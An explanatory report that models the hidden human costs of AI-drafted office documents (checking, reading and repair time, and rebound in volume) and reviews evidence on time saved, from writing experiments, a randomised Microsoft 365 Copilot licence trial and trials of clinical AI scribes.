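# Does generative AI make busywork cheaper? Time saved, time added and the evidence from workplaces

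## What busywork is and how its cost is counted

Busywork is work that takes time but adds little to what an organisation or its clients want, whether or not a rule requires it. In offices, much of it is written, such as status reports, minutes, forms and emails that confirm other emails. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, can draft all of these in seconds, and office workers have had easy access to such tools since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Faster drafting may not reduce the total time spent on busywork, because somebody has to tell the software what to write and check the result, and other people have to read it. Authors may also produce more documents when each one takes little effort.

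Effective cost is all the human time a document takes (writing, checking, reading and repair), multiplied by the number of documents and valued at what that time could otherwise produce. Each part can change separately, and some changes can raise the effective cost.

### Dull work and useless work

How tedious a task is doesn't reliably show whether it is busywork. A doctor may find it mind-numbing to type up a routine visit, but the next doctor to see the patient relies on the note. A quarterly report that nobody opens changes nothing, so it is busywork even if its author enjoyed writing it.

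A high price also doesn't prove that a document is useful. Love's *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?* retells the case of a consultant who charged around £12,000 for a two-page report, which a pharmaceutical client meant to present at a global strategy meeting. The meeting never got to that item, and the client did not use the report. If the earlier speakers had kept to time, the report might have counted as useful work. People therefore sometimes learn only afterwards which of their documents were busywork.

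Routine documentation is a wider category that covers recurring written work such as notes, status reports, emails and forms. Some of it is busywork and some is not, and a single document often contains both. Patient records are necessary, for example, but entering the same fact in them twice is busywork. *Evaluating Nurses’ Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), a focus-group study of hospital nurses, gives examples of this duplication. Eight nurses reported having to enter the same finding, such as a patient's position in bed, in several places. One described a prompt for the patient's COVID vaccination status when the answer was already on the screen.

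Some of the nurses also felt that certain entries served to "cover" the person making them more than to help the patient. These entries are hard to classify because a hospital that fears lawsuits wants proof of what its staff did, so a defensive entry can serve the organisation while doing nothing for the patient. How much it protects the hospital is an empirical question that the nurse making the entry is badly placed to judge.

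### How many people think their work is useless

The best-known claim about the scale of pointless work comes from the anthropologist David Graeber (2013), in *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*. John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that technology would bring a 15-hour working week by the end of the century. Graeber thought the technology had arrived but that pointless jobs, many of them administrative, had taken up the time it freed. He wrote that "huge swathes of people" spend their working lives on tasks they secretly believe are unnecessary. In a 2018 book, he sorted such jobs into five types. The "box tickers", who spend their days on useless documents and surveys, come closest to busywork in the sense used here. One of them, a performance officer at a British local council, told Graeber that the job meant "feeding the beast" with meaningless numbers.

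Graeber relied on a 2015 YouGov poll, in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, and on a Dutch poll with a similar result. A report on American office workers found that they spent 46% of their time in 2016 on email, administrative tasks, non-essential interruptions and wasteful meetings. Graeber also counted those hours as pointless, and concluded that society could drop at least half of all work without noticing.

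Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, objected to both steps. Someone who reports spending the morning on email may not think it was pointless, and someone whose work helps customers or a neighbourhood may still say it makes no "meaningful contribution to the world". They instead used a large European survey that interviews workers at home and asks how often they feel they are doing useful work. In 2015, 4.8% of 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries answered "rarely" or "never", down from more than 7% ten years earlier. The share was 4.8% among clerical support workers, the same as the overall share, and 1.9% among business and administration professionals. It was 15.2% among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport, whose work Graeber had considered plainly useful.

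Other surveys fall in between. Dur and Van Lent (2019), in *Socially Useless Jobs*, found that 8% of some 27,000 workers in 37 countries disagreed in 2015 that their job is useful to society, while another 17% neither agreed nor disagreed. Using American data, the sociologist Simon Walo found that 19% of 1,811 respondents never or rarely felt that they did useful work with a positive impact on community and society, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless* (2023). His results also partly support Graeber's claims about which jobs people find pointless. Among workers with equally routine jobs, equal autonomy and equally good managers, those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their work useless.

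Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Robert Dur told Love, about the American figure, that a question about one's community and society sets a higher standard than one about usefulness in general. The share of workers who say their job falls short rises with the standard, from 5% for "useful work" to 37% for a contribution to the world, although the countries differ too. There is also disagreement about what the answers measure. In the European data, feeling useful correlated most strongly with being treated with respect by the boss (0.32), and next with being able to apply one's own ideas. Soffia and colleagues conclude that bad management can keep people from seeing the value of what they do. Graeber conceded in the original essay that "there can be no objective measure of social value", which is why he relied on asking the workers.

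A larger problem with using any of these surveys to measure busywork is that they ask about whole jobs. A social worker who loses a day a week to forms that nobody reads will still rightly call the job useful. So neither 5% nor 37% is an estimate of the share of working hours spent on busywork.

Occupational psychologists have come closer by asking about tasks. *Stress as Offense to Self* (Semmer, Tschan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that certain tasks, including unnecessary ones, cause strain because workers see them as illegitimate. *When Illegitimate Tasks Threaten Patient Safety Culture* (Cullati, Semmer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey about such tasks among staff at the Geneva University Hospitals in late 2016. Of the 2,478 respondents analysed, 31.0% frequently met unnecessary tasks. That is well above 5%, even though nurses and doctors have little reason to doubt that their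 jobs matter.

The 31% figure has weaknesses. Only 35% of the staff took part, and those with grievances may have been keener to do so. The questionnaire also covers more than pointless tasks. *Do illegitimate tasks matter for registered nurses' work motivation?*, a Swedish study that used the same scale, lists the four items on unnecessary tasks. Two ask whether a task makes sense or has "to be done at all". The other two ask whether it would disappear, or take less effort, if the organisation ran differently or if colleagues made fewer mistakes. Cullati and colleagues counted anyone who answered "quite often" or "very often" to at least half the items, so a nurse who thinks every task is worthwhile but badly organised could be counted in the 31%. The scale also measures how often people meet such tasks, not how long the tasks take. Nobody in this line of research has produced a figure for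 hours of busywork, so estimates of what AI saves on it have to start from particular documents.

### What a language model does with a document

The programs that draft office text are large language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it can predict how a passage of text continues. A worker types an instruction and usually adds material such as rough notes, last month's report or a meeting transcript. The model then builds its answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. The same process can turn notes into a report, reduce the report to a five-line summary, fill in a form or answer an email. Someone has to check the result, because the text is fluent whether or not its facts are right, and the model has no access to what the worker knows but did not type.

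The computing itself costs very little. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that answered 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and the price of producing office prose may be falling at a different rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates for mathematics tests alone, which range from about 3-fold to 24.5-fold a year. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall is a subsidy from investors.

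These doubts matter little for the cost of a document, because when AI generates the text, nearly all of the remaining cost is human time. Suppose a worker's time costs the employer $40 an hour. At that rate, 30 cents pays for 27 seconds of work, and $0.0004 pays for less than a twentieth of a second. A long report takes more computing than an exam answer, but even at $0.04, a hundred times as much, it would cost less than four seconds of the worker's time.

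That time would disappear only if people could use the text without reading it, and they cannot yet count on that even with the strongest models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of these models, including the top two in its own capability ranking, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to the group's *Our latest work*.

### The cost of one document

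The human time that goes into one document can be written as

c = w + v + n·r + q·f

Here w is the time spent writing, or with AI the time spent prompting, and v is the time the author spends checking. There are n readers, who spend r minutes each. The last term covers repair: q is the chance that somebody has to put the document right, or chase its author for what it left out, and f is the time this takes. The author's cost is w + v. The rest is the reader's cost, which falls on other people. If an organisation produces N such documents a month, the total is

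T = N·c

This example uses invented numbers to show how the author's time and the readers' time interact. Without AI, an employee writes a report in 60 minutes, including rereading, and five colleagues spend 6 minutes each reading it. With AI, the author spends 15 minutes on the prompt and 10 on checking, but each reader needs 8 minutes because the text is longer and the point is harder to find.

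| Minutes per report (invented figures) | By hand | With AI | With AI and some repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or prompting (w) | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Checking (v) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Five readers (n·r) | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Repair (q·f) | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total (c) | 90 | 65 | 77 |
| Growth in volume that cancels the saving | – | 38% | 17% |

The author's time falls from 60 minutes to 25, or 58%, while the total for author and readers falls from 90 to 65, or 28%. The total saving is 30 percentage points smaller because readers accounted for a third of the original time and now take longer. A researcher who timed only authors would report the 58% figure, which is accurate for authors but not for everyone involved.

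If one report in ten needs two hours of repair, that adds an average of 12 minutes per report, bringing the total to 77 minutes. That rate is plausible, because an author who spends 10 minutes checking work that used to take an hour to think through will miss things. The result may be workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task.

In the example, the author saves 35 minutes and each reader loses 2, so the AI version takes more human time than the one written without AI if it has 18 or more readers, or 12 or more with repairs included. A memo to a whole department is therefore riskier to write with AI than a note to one colleague, unless the AI makes the text quicker to read. For example, an author who used it to cut the report to half a page might bring r down to 3 minutes, which would save the readers time as well.

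The total time T also depends on the number of documents, N. A document takes time c₀ before AI and c₁ after, so the total falls only if N grows by a factor smaller than c₀/c₁. In the example that ratio is 90/65, or 1.38, so writing 38% more reports cancels the saving. With repairs included, the ratio is 90/77, and 17% more reports are enough. In that case, an author who goes from six reports a month to seven uses up almost all of the saving.

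A task that takes very little time on each occasion (a small c) can still take a lot of time in total (a large T). Hawaii Pacific Health, a group of four hospitals, once invited its staff to nominate anything in the electronic record that they found badly designed, unnecessary or "just plain stupid". *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) made the campaign widely known. One of the nominated items was a single click that took about 1,700 nursing hours a month, according to HealthExec's *How to restore meaningfulness and do away with ‘stupid stuff’ in EHRs*. Epic, the software's vendor, explains that nurses clicked to record that they had completed their hourly round of patients, and that the habit had become so mechanical that the record did not always match the care. If finding the right screen and clicking took half a minute (a guess), 1,700 hours would mean about 200,000 entries a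 month.

A drafting tool could not have done much about that, since there was nothing to draft. The hospitals dropped the requirement, which brought N to zero. They kept a separate category for documentation that was "necessary, but inefficient", where lowering c is the right aim. The same choice between removing a task and making it quicker arises with the report nobody reads. AI cuts the time spent on it by the full 58%, as there are no readers to lose time, but the author still spends 25 minutes on a report nobody uses, while abolishing it would save all 60. The quicker version may also survive longer, because nobody minds it enough to complain.

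### When cheaper writing raises the total

Whether volume grows depends on who decides to write. Usually the author decides, and considers their own time but gives little or no weight to the minutes that five colleagues will spend reading. So it makes sense to assume that N responds only to the author's time, and to ask how strongly it must respond before the total goes up.

Call the author's cost a and everyone else's cost b, so that a = w + v, b = n·r + q·f, and c = a + b. Let e be the elasticity of volume with respect to a: when a falls by 1%, the number of documents rises by e per cent. Now let a fall by 1% while b stays put. Only the author's part of each document has become cheaper, so the time per document falls by a/(a + b) per cent. The number of documents rises by e per cent. Total time therefore goes up if

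e > a/(a + b)

Calculus gives the same answer. If N = k·a^(−e), where k is a constant, the total is T = k·a^(−e)·(a + b), and its derivative with respect to a is N·[1 − e·(a + b)/a]. The derivative is negative exactly when e exceeds a/(a + b), and in that case lowering a raises T.

If a document takes no reader time, b is zero and the threshold is 1, so volume must grow at least in proportion to the saving before the total rises. Reader time lowers the threshold. For the handwritten report it is 60/90, or 0.67. With AI already in use it is 25/65, or 0.38, and with repairs 0.32. As drafting tools improve, the author's share of the total time shrinks, so each further improvement has less to save and it takes less extra volume to cancel out the gain.

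That condition holds only for small changes, but the example cuts the author's time from 60 minutes to 25 and also raises the readers' time. Volume then grows by a factor of (60/25)^e, or 2.4^e. Total time rises if this factor exceeds 90/65, the ratio of old to new time per report, which happens when the elasticity is above 0.37. Counting repairs, the threshold is 0.18, an elasticity at which a 10% cut in the author's time produces only about 2% more reports. Growth in the volume of work because each piece takes less time to produce is called rebound. Parkinson's law, the adage that work expands to fill the time available for it, describes the borderline case in which rebound absorbs the entire saving.

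The elasticity must differ greatly between kinds of document. A doctor writes one note per visit, and the number of visits depends on patients and appointment slots, so writing notes faster need not produce more of them unless the clinic uses the freed time to see more patients. A form that the law requires once a year stays at one a year unless the law changes. Emails, updates and proposals have no such limit. They also have the most readers, so the threshold is lowest for the documents whose numbers can grow most easily.

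A rise in T may be worthwhile if, for example, a charity sends out more grant applications because each takes less time, and wins more grants. The formula counts only minutes, not what the documents achieve. But busywork by definition achieves little, so the extra minutes are a fair measure of the damage it does.

### What the hour is worth elsewhere

The opportunity cost of an hour of busywork is the value of what the same person would otherwise have done with that hour. Busywork can get cheaper or more expensive in this second sense too, and the two costs don't necessarily move together.

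Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month on busywork, and an hour of its other work brings in $40. The busywork costs $4,000 in forgone output. AI then cuts the busywork to 70 hours, but it also raises the value of an hour of other work to $60. The busywork now costs 70 × $60, or $4,200. The hours have fallen by 30%, but the cost has risen by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). With a 30% cut in hours, the cost breaks even if the value of an hour of other work rises by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

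The team in the example is better off than before because it has 30 more hours for other work, and each of those hours yields more. But the remaining busywork now costs more, so there is more to gain from getting rid of it. A manager who put up with 100 hours of pointless reporting at $40 an hour has a somewhat stronger reason to cut the remaining 70 hours at $60 an hour.

The value of the hour can also fall. If AI takes over the useful part of someone's job and leaves the forms, an hour of that person's other work may be worth less to the employer than before. The busywork then costs the employer less, even though it takes just as long. If the worker would otherwise be idle, saving an hour of busywork is worth nothing to the employer until there is something else to do with it, though the worker may be glad of the rest. The usual way to put a money value on such savings is to multiply the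 hours saved by the wage. This ignores all of these cases because it assumes that each freed hour goes to work worth exactly what the employer pays for it.

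## How much faster office workers write and handle email

Within months of ChatGPT's release, researchers began timing people who used generative AI. The first experiments gave participants a task the researchers had chosen and found large time savings. Later trials followed workers through ordinary weeks, when only part of their work suited the tool, and found much smaller savings.

### Early experiments on chosen tasks

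Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and human resources staff. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, a random half got access to ChatGPT. They took about 40% less time than the others, and graders from the same occupations scored their texts 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved the most, which narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

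*Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40% better. Quality again improved more for the weaker half of consultants (43%) than for the stronger half (17%). But on a business problem that the researchers chose because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

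Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at work*, studied some 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave about 1,600 of them a tool that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. It introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues an hour. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, while the most experienced gained very little, probably because the tool was trained on the best agents' conversations and so offered them little that was new.

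That 14% is close to a whole-job figure because support agents spend most of the day in chats. Most office jobs are more varied. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, point out that participants in laboratory studies do a single task, usually one that suits the tool, and are told to use it. At work, people do a mix of tasks and often don't use AI even where it would help.

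A large time saving on one task is a much smaller saving over the whole week. The share of the week saved is the share spent on the task, times the portion of the task done with AI, times the saving on that portion. Suppose a marketer spends a fifth of the week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, and uses AI for half of it. A 40% saving on that half frees 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4% of the week, which is a little over an hour and a half out of 40 hours.

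The laboratory tasks were also easier to hand to a model than most office writing, because the instructions contained everything the writer needed. An employee who wants a useful draft has to tell the model about the client, the last meeting and what the boss dislikes. No colleague had to act on the press releases afterwards, so Noy and Zhang measured the time spent by writers but not by readers.

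### Copilot licences by lottery

A field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot better reflects ordinary office weeks. Copilot adds a language model to programs many offices already use. It summarises email threads and drafts replies in Outlook, transcribes and summarises video meetings in Teams, and drafts text and answers questions about documents in Word.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. At the time, Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences, and participating firms agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random. Half of the workers received a licence. Firms were supposed to keep these assignments for six months, and workers with a licence didn't have to use it. At firms that shared job details, participants were mostly early- or mid-career analysts, project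 managers and similar staff.

The researchers measured outcomes using usage records, which Microsoft's programs create whenever someone opens a message, joins a meeting or edits a file. They had at least four months of these records from before the lottery, so they could compare how each licence-holder's week changed with how it changed for colleagues at the same firm who had not drawn a licence. This avoids relying on people's memory of how long things took. But the records don't include any content, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an email was useful or a reply was good.

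More than 90% of licence-holders tried Copilot at least once, but on average they used it in only 41% of the weeks. The share using it each week peaked at 55% at the start and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at the lowest firm to 75% at the highest. The firm people worked for predicted their use more than twice as well as how they had worked before the trial, and more than five times as well as their industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain some of the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

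### Time saved on email

Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence cut this by 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to the latest version of the results, from November 2025. Participants who used the tool saved 2 hours, or 17%. These savings are 3.5% of a 40-hour week for everyone with a licence and 5% for users.

The 1.4 hours is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being given a tool, including for people who hardly used it. It is the relevant figure for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for a whole department, because some people there will hardly use the tool either. A hundred licences would free about 140 hours a week, or about 17 minutes per person per working day.

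The figure for users is harder to obtain, because people who take up a new tool differ from those who ignore it. A direct comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of Copilot with the habits of keen users. The researchers therefore start from the lottery result and scale it up:

effect on users = effect of a licence / (share of users with a licence − share of users without one)

The second share is above zero because some workers who lost the lottery got a licence anyway. Dividing 1.4 hours by the difference between the two shares gives 2 hours, so that difference must be about 0.7. This fits the November abstract by Dillon and colleagues, in which 80% of the workers who won a licence used the tool.

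The formula assumes that people who don't count as users save no time, so its result depends on how a user is defined. The research team has published several sets of figures that use different definitions.

| Version | Email time counted | Effect of a licence, per week | Effect on users, per week | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues, January 2025 (56 firms, over 6,000 workers) | Reading only | 12 minutes (7%) | 31 minutes (18%) | People who used it at least weekly |
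| Dillon and colleagues, first draft of the second paper (6,000 workers) | All email | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) | "Workers who used the tool" |
| Dillon and colleagues, May 2025 (66 firms, 7,137 workers) | All email | 1.3 hours (11%) | 3.6 hours (31%) | People who used it in at least half of the weeks |
| Dillon and colleagues, November 2025 (same firms and workers) | All email | 1.4 hours (12%) | 2 hours (17%) | The 80% who used it, measured in the second half of the trial |

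The May figure of 3.6 hours, which would be 9% of a 40-hour week, is probably too high. It divides the whole saving among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, even though part of that saving came from people who used it less often. If these occasional users made up half of the licence-holders and saved half an hour each (an invented figure), the regular users would have saved 2.9 hours. The November definition counts nearly everyone who used Copilot at all, which removes most of the problem. The effect of a licence does not depend on who counts as a user, and it barely changed between the last three versions.

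The meaning of "time on email" remains somewhat uncertain. In January, the researchers counted only the minutes for which a message was open, which came to 2.8 hours a week for workers without a licence. The May paper counts sessions, which start when someone opens a message and last until more than 15 minutes pass without their opening another. If a worker opens two messages ten minutes apart, all ten minutes count as email, even if the worker spent them on a spreadsheet.

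This helps explain how the same tool could save 12 minutes by one measure and 1.3 hours by the other. The January measure leaves out the time people spend writing replies, so it probably understates the saving. The session measure may overstate it, because a worker who opens fewer messages, or opens them in batches, will have shorter sessions even if the work takes just as long. Licence-holders did open about 7 fewer messages a week, out of 158. In January, Dillon and colleagues also suspected that some users were searching their mail through Copilot's separate chat window. Neither measure would count that as time spent on email.

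Microsoft's own *The 11-by-11 Tipping Point* puts the average Copilot user's saving at 14 minutes a day, or 70 minutes a week. If that covers everything people do with Copilot, it is well below the 2 hours a week that the session measure gives for email alone. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of people, but a user's true saving on email could plausibly be anywhere from half an hour to two hours a week, or 1% to 5% of working time.

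### How the email saving came about

Copilot could save time on email by drafting replies or by making incoming mail quicker to deal with. In the trial's January figures, at least some of the saving came from reading, as licence-holders opened about 6% fewer messages and spent about 3% less time on each one they opened. Copilot may also have saved them time on writing.

How people cut their email time depended on their job. Managers, who received the most email at around 200 messages a week, mainly opened fewer messages. Non-managers mainly spent less time on each message, and they also replied about 10% sooner. A manager copied in on a long thread may need only a summary, while someone who has to act on the message usually still has to open it.

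Licence-holders replied to as many email threads as before (between 13 and 14 a week) and no more slowly, so there is little sign that they read less because they were neglecting their mail. Dillon and colleagues conclude that users did roughly the same amount of email work in less time. These measures would not detect a prompt reply that was wrong because the summary had left something out.

Although email took less time, people did not answer more of it. The number of threads, meetings and finished documents stayed about the same, so there was little rebound over these six months. Users gained about an hour and a half a week of working time without email interruptions, and worked a quarter of an hour less outside their regular hours, a fall of 9%.

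### Documents and meetings

The trial found much weaker effects on documents than on email, even though language models are best known for drafting text. The January paper reported that users finished Word documents 12% faster, which cut nearly a day from an average of seven and a half days. This is calendar time from the first edit until 90% of all edits are made, and a document can sit untouched for most of it. Finishing sooner may help whoever needs the document, but it doesn't mean anyone spent fewer hours on it.

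Average completion time also fell because licence-holders produced more documents that took under a week, and just as many that took longer. Someone who writes an extra two-page memo alongside the usual long report lowers their average without finishing the report any earlier.

Most of this effect disappeared in the May version, which covered more firms and used a stricter margin of error. The change in average completion time was too small to distinguish from chance. Only documents with several contributors showed a clear effect, with regular users finishing them about three days (25%) sooner. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable using AI to keep up with their colleagues' edits than to draft text. The November version found no significant change in the time people spend writing documents.

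Participants also spent little of the week writing documents. More than half did not use Word regularly, and those who did spent only 1.6 hours a week in it. Cutting that time by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, would have saved each regular user about 40 minutes a week.

People used Copilot most in Teams, but they spent as long in meetings as before, about five hours a week. They became very slightly more likely to join late or leave early. Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. Summaries might make meetings more useful, so people move other work into them and use up any time saved. Or people may be unable to shorten a meeting on their own, since its length depends on everyone who attends.

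The researchers favour the second explanation, because the kinds of meetings people attended barely changed. The exception was a rise in large meetings, mostly in the first month, which were probably Copilot training. The second explanation also fits the email result, because people can reorganise their inbox without asking anyone. But in the January paper, meeting time fell significantly at about as many firms as it rose. The average of zero could therefore be the result of real changes in opposite directions, so the evidence for the second explanation is not strong.

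### One licence-holder in a team

The median worker in the trial had one close coworker with a Copilot licence, or about 12% of the team. So the trial measured the effect of giving Copilot to someone whose coworkers mostly didn't have it, not the effect of giving it to a company's whole staff.

If everyone had Copilot, the time saved could be larger or smaller than in the trial. If meetings stay long because nobody can shorten them alone, a team in which everyone trusts the automatic summary might hold fewer meetings or invite fewer people, saving time that the trial could not detect. But the licence-holders were mostly reading email from colleagues who did not have Copilot. If those colleagues had it too, they might send more or longer messages, leaving each reader with more to read.

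To examine this, Dillon and colleagues split the workers into two groups by how many of their close coworkers had a licence. A licence saved 1.4 hours of email a week in the group with more licensed coworkers and 1.2 hours in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Even in the first group, only 37% of coworkers had Copilot on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about teams in which everyone has it.

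Workers in the control group had no Copilot licence but were free to use ChatGPT or other tools, and some probably did. The trial therefore compares Copilot with whatever people were already using, and the saving over having no AI at all may be larger. The firms were early adopters and may have picked participants likely to take to the tool, which would push the estimates up. But Dillon and colleagues note that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial, because everyone in it had only an even chance of getting a licence.

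### Microsoft's part in the research

Microsoft sells Copilot, and three of the four researchers behind the main paper worked there at the time. Dillon and colleagues disclose this and say the company reviewed the paper for privacy but left the results to them. In *Generative AI in Real World Workplaces*, which covers a wider collection of Microsoft studies, Jaffe (2024) acknowledges that the company paid for all of them and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

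The lottery and the automatic records leave less room for bias than a customer survey would. It is also reassuring that the November version replaced the 31% figure with 17%. But Microsoft's publicity piece *3 Key Insights from Real World Research on AI Usage* highlights a consumer goods company where employees with Copilot spent 31% less time reading email, and a telecommunications company where they spent 23% less. The average reduction across all firms in the January paper was 7% for licence-holders and 18% for users. With dozens of firms in a trial, a few will show large effects by luck alone, so a buyer shouldn't expect to match them.

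The Decoder's news article *AI boosts workplace productivity but effects vary by role* describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same trial, in which employees with Copilot read 11% fewer emails and spent 4% less time on them. It also cites a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, in which 29% of AI users were "power users" who reported saving more than 30 minutes a day. That is over two and a half hours a week, more than the average user saved on email in the trial, even by the generous session measure. The survey figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee would save because it covers the most enthusiastic users and relies on their own estimates.

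### Older tools than those now in use

All of these results come from outdated tools. The support agents' assistant ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, which predates ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT within a few months of its release, and the consultants used GPT-4 in 2023. The Copilot trial covered the product's first year on the market and ended in October 2024. Dillon and colleagues caution that the tools were less developed then and workers less familiar with them, so long-run use may look different.

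Better models should save more time on email, because their drafts should need less correction and people should be able to rely on their summaries more often. But the time email takes up limits how much a tool can save. To free a tenth of a 40-hour week through email alone, a tool would have to cut the 11.7 hours spent on it by about a third, twice the reduction users achieved in the trial. Cutting those hours by half would free 15% of the week. Savings beyond that would have to come from other parts of the job.

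A stronger model helps less with obstacles unrelated to the quality of the text. Use varied more than tenfold between firms with the same product, and meetings did not get shorter even though people used Copilot in them more than anywhere else. Whichever model they use, it is up to firms to train their staff and change how they run meetings.

The larger change since 2024 is that AI systems can work as agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching a mailbox, filling in a form and sending the result, without a new instruction for each step. None of these experiments tested an agent. In its first year, Copilot drafted or summarised when asked, and a person then read the output and decided what to do with it. An agent that handled routine mail on its own could save most of that person's time too, provided that nobody had to check its work. Current models are not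 yet reliable enough to go unchecked in every job, as Epoch AI found when it tried them on its own work. Simple tasks, such as confirming a meeting time, may require much less reliability.

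## Clinical notes: the best-measured case

Medical notes are easier to study than office email. The number of notes depends mainly on how many patients come, and patient-record software logs the time spent on notes. An observer can also time the visit separately from the paperwork. Most of a note is not busywork, so these studies show whether AI saves time on writing that somebody needs.

Clinicians spend so much time in electronic records that there is plenty to save. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from five American academic health systems that had introduced AI scribes, tools that listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. Before getting a scribe, clinicians spent 7.4 hours in the electronic record for every 8 hours of scheduled patient time, including about 3.5 hours outside the schedule, for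 example in the evening or on a day off.

Writing notes took 2.7 of the 7.4 hours of record work. The rest went on tasks such as reading old records, dealing with test results and answering patients' messages, so even a perfect scribe would leave most of the work in place. *Beyond Time Saved* repeats the common claim that doctors spend two hours on records for every hour with patients. That ratio is about double the one in these logs, though the two may define patient time differently.

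### From recording to signature

The clinician first asks the patient's permission and starts the recording, which adds a few seconds. During the visit, speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript. The clinician can stop typing and look at the patient, which accounts for much of the time saved. But the scribe can only record what is said aloud, so a doctor who would have silently typed a finding now has to say it. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, describes them talking for both the patient and the scribe at once.

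After the visit, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note with the usual headings. The tool studied at Singapore General Hospital in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) took 10 to 30 seconds to do this. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it, adds whatever nobody said aloud and signs it. If the scribe is not connected to the patient record, the clinician also has to copy the note into it.

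Writing time (w) falls and checking time (v) rises. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, one physician, Rebecca Andrews, says that reviewing now takes up the time saved on writing. Clinicians vary in how much they check. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an Australian hospital trial, found that they accepted 58% of drafts unchanged. Those drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may not have read them closely.

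### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA were randomly assigned to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or carry on as usual. Over two months, from November 2024, time per note fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell 1.7% more than in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. The margins of error for the two products overlap widely, so the trial does not show that Nabla is better.

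UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind these percentages. Physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no new tool, also got faster, going from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. Subtracting those 18 seconds leaves 23 seconds per note attributable to the scribe, or 7 minutes 40 seconds over 20 patients.

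Without a control group, the saving over 20 patients would have appeared to be 13 minutes 40 seconds. Many studies of scribes make only this before-and-after comparison, and *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* identifies this weakness in most of the earlier research.

The UCLA figure is an intent-to-treat effect, and the physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it averaged about 78 seconds per visit with Nabla.

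The other trial took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, where 66 clinicians received a scribe made by Abridge. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge design. Everyone eventually got the tool, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial. The researchers could therefore compare clinicians who had the scribe both with those still waiting for it and with their own earlier weeks.

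Summaries of this trial differ on the time saved. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports that documentation time fell by 30 minutes a day. But Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk by the investigators, gives 30 minutes as the reduction in work outside working hours. Time in notes fell by 21 minutes, so that is the figure to compare with other studies.

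The 30-minute after-hours saving is also less certain. Converting the logs to a standard eight-hour day had produced some extreme values, and when Afshar and Baumann dropped the top 3% of observations, it shrank to 0.19 hours, or 11 minutes, and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes was more robust, and was still 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, after they removed the top 0.5%.

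A third randomised trial, in which clinicians used two scribe tools in turn, also found that they spent less time on notes and had less burnout, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*.
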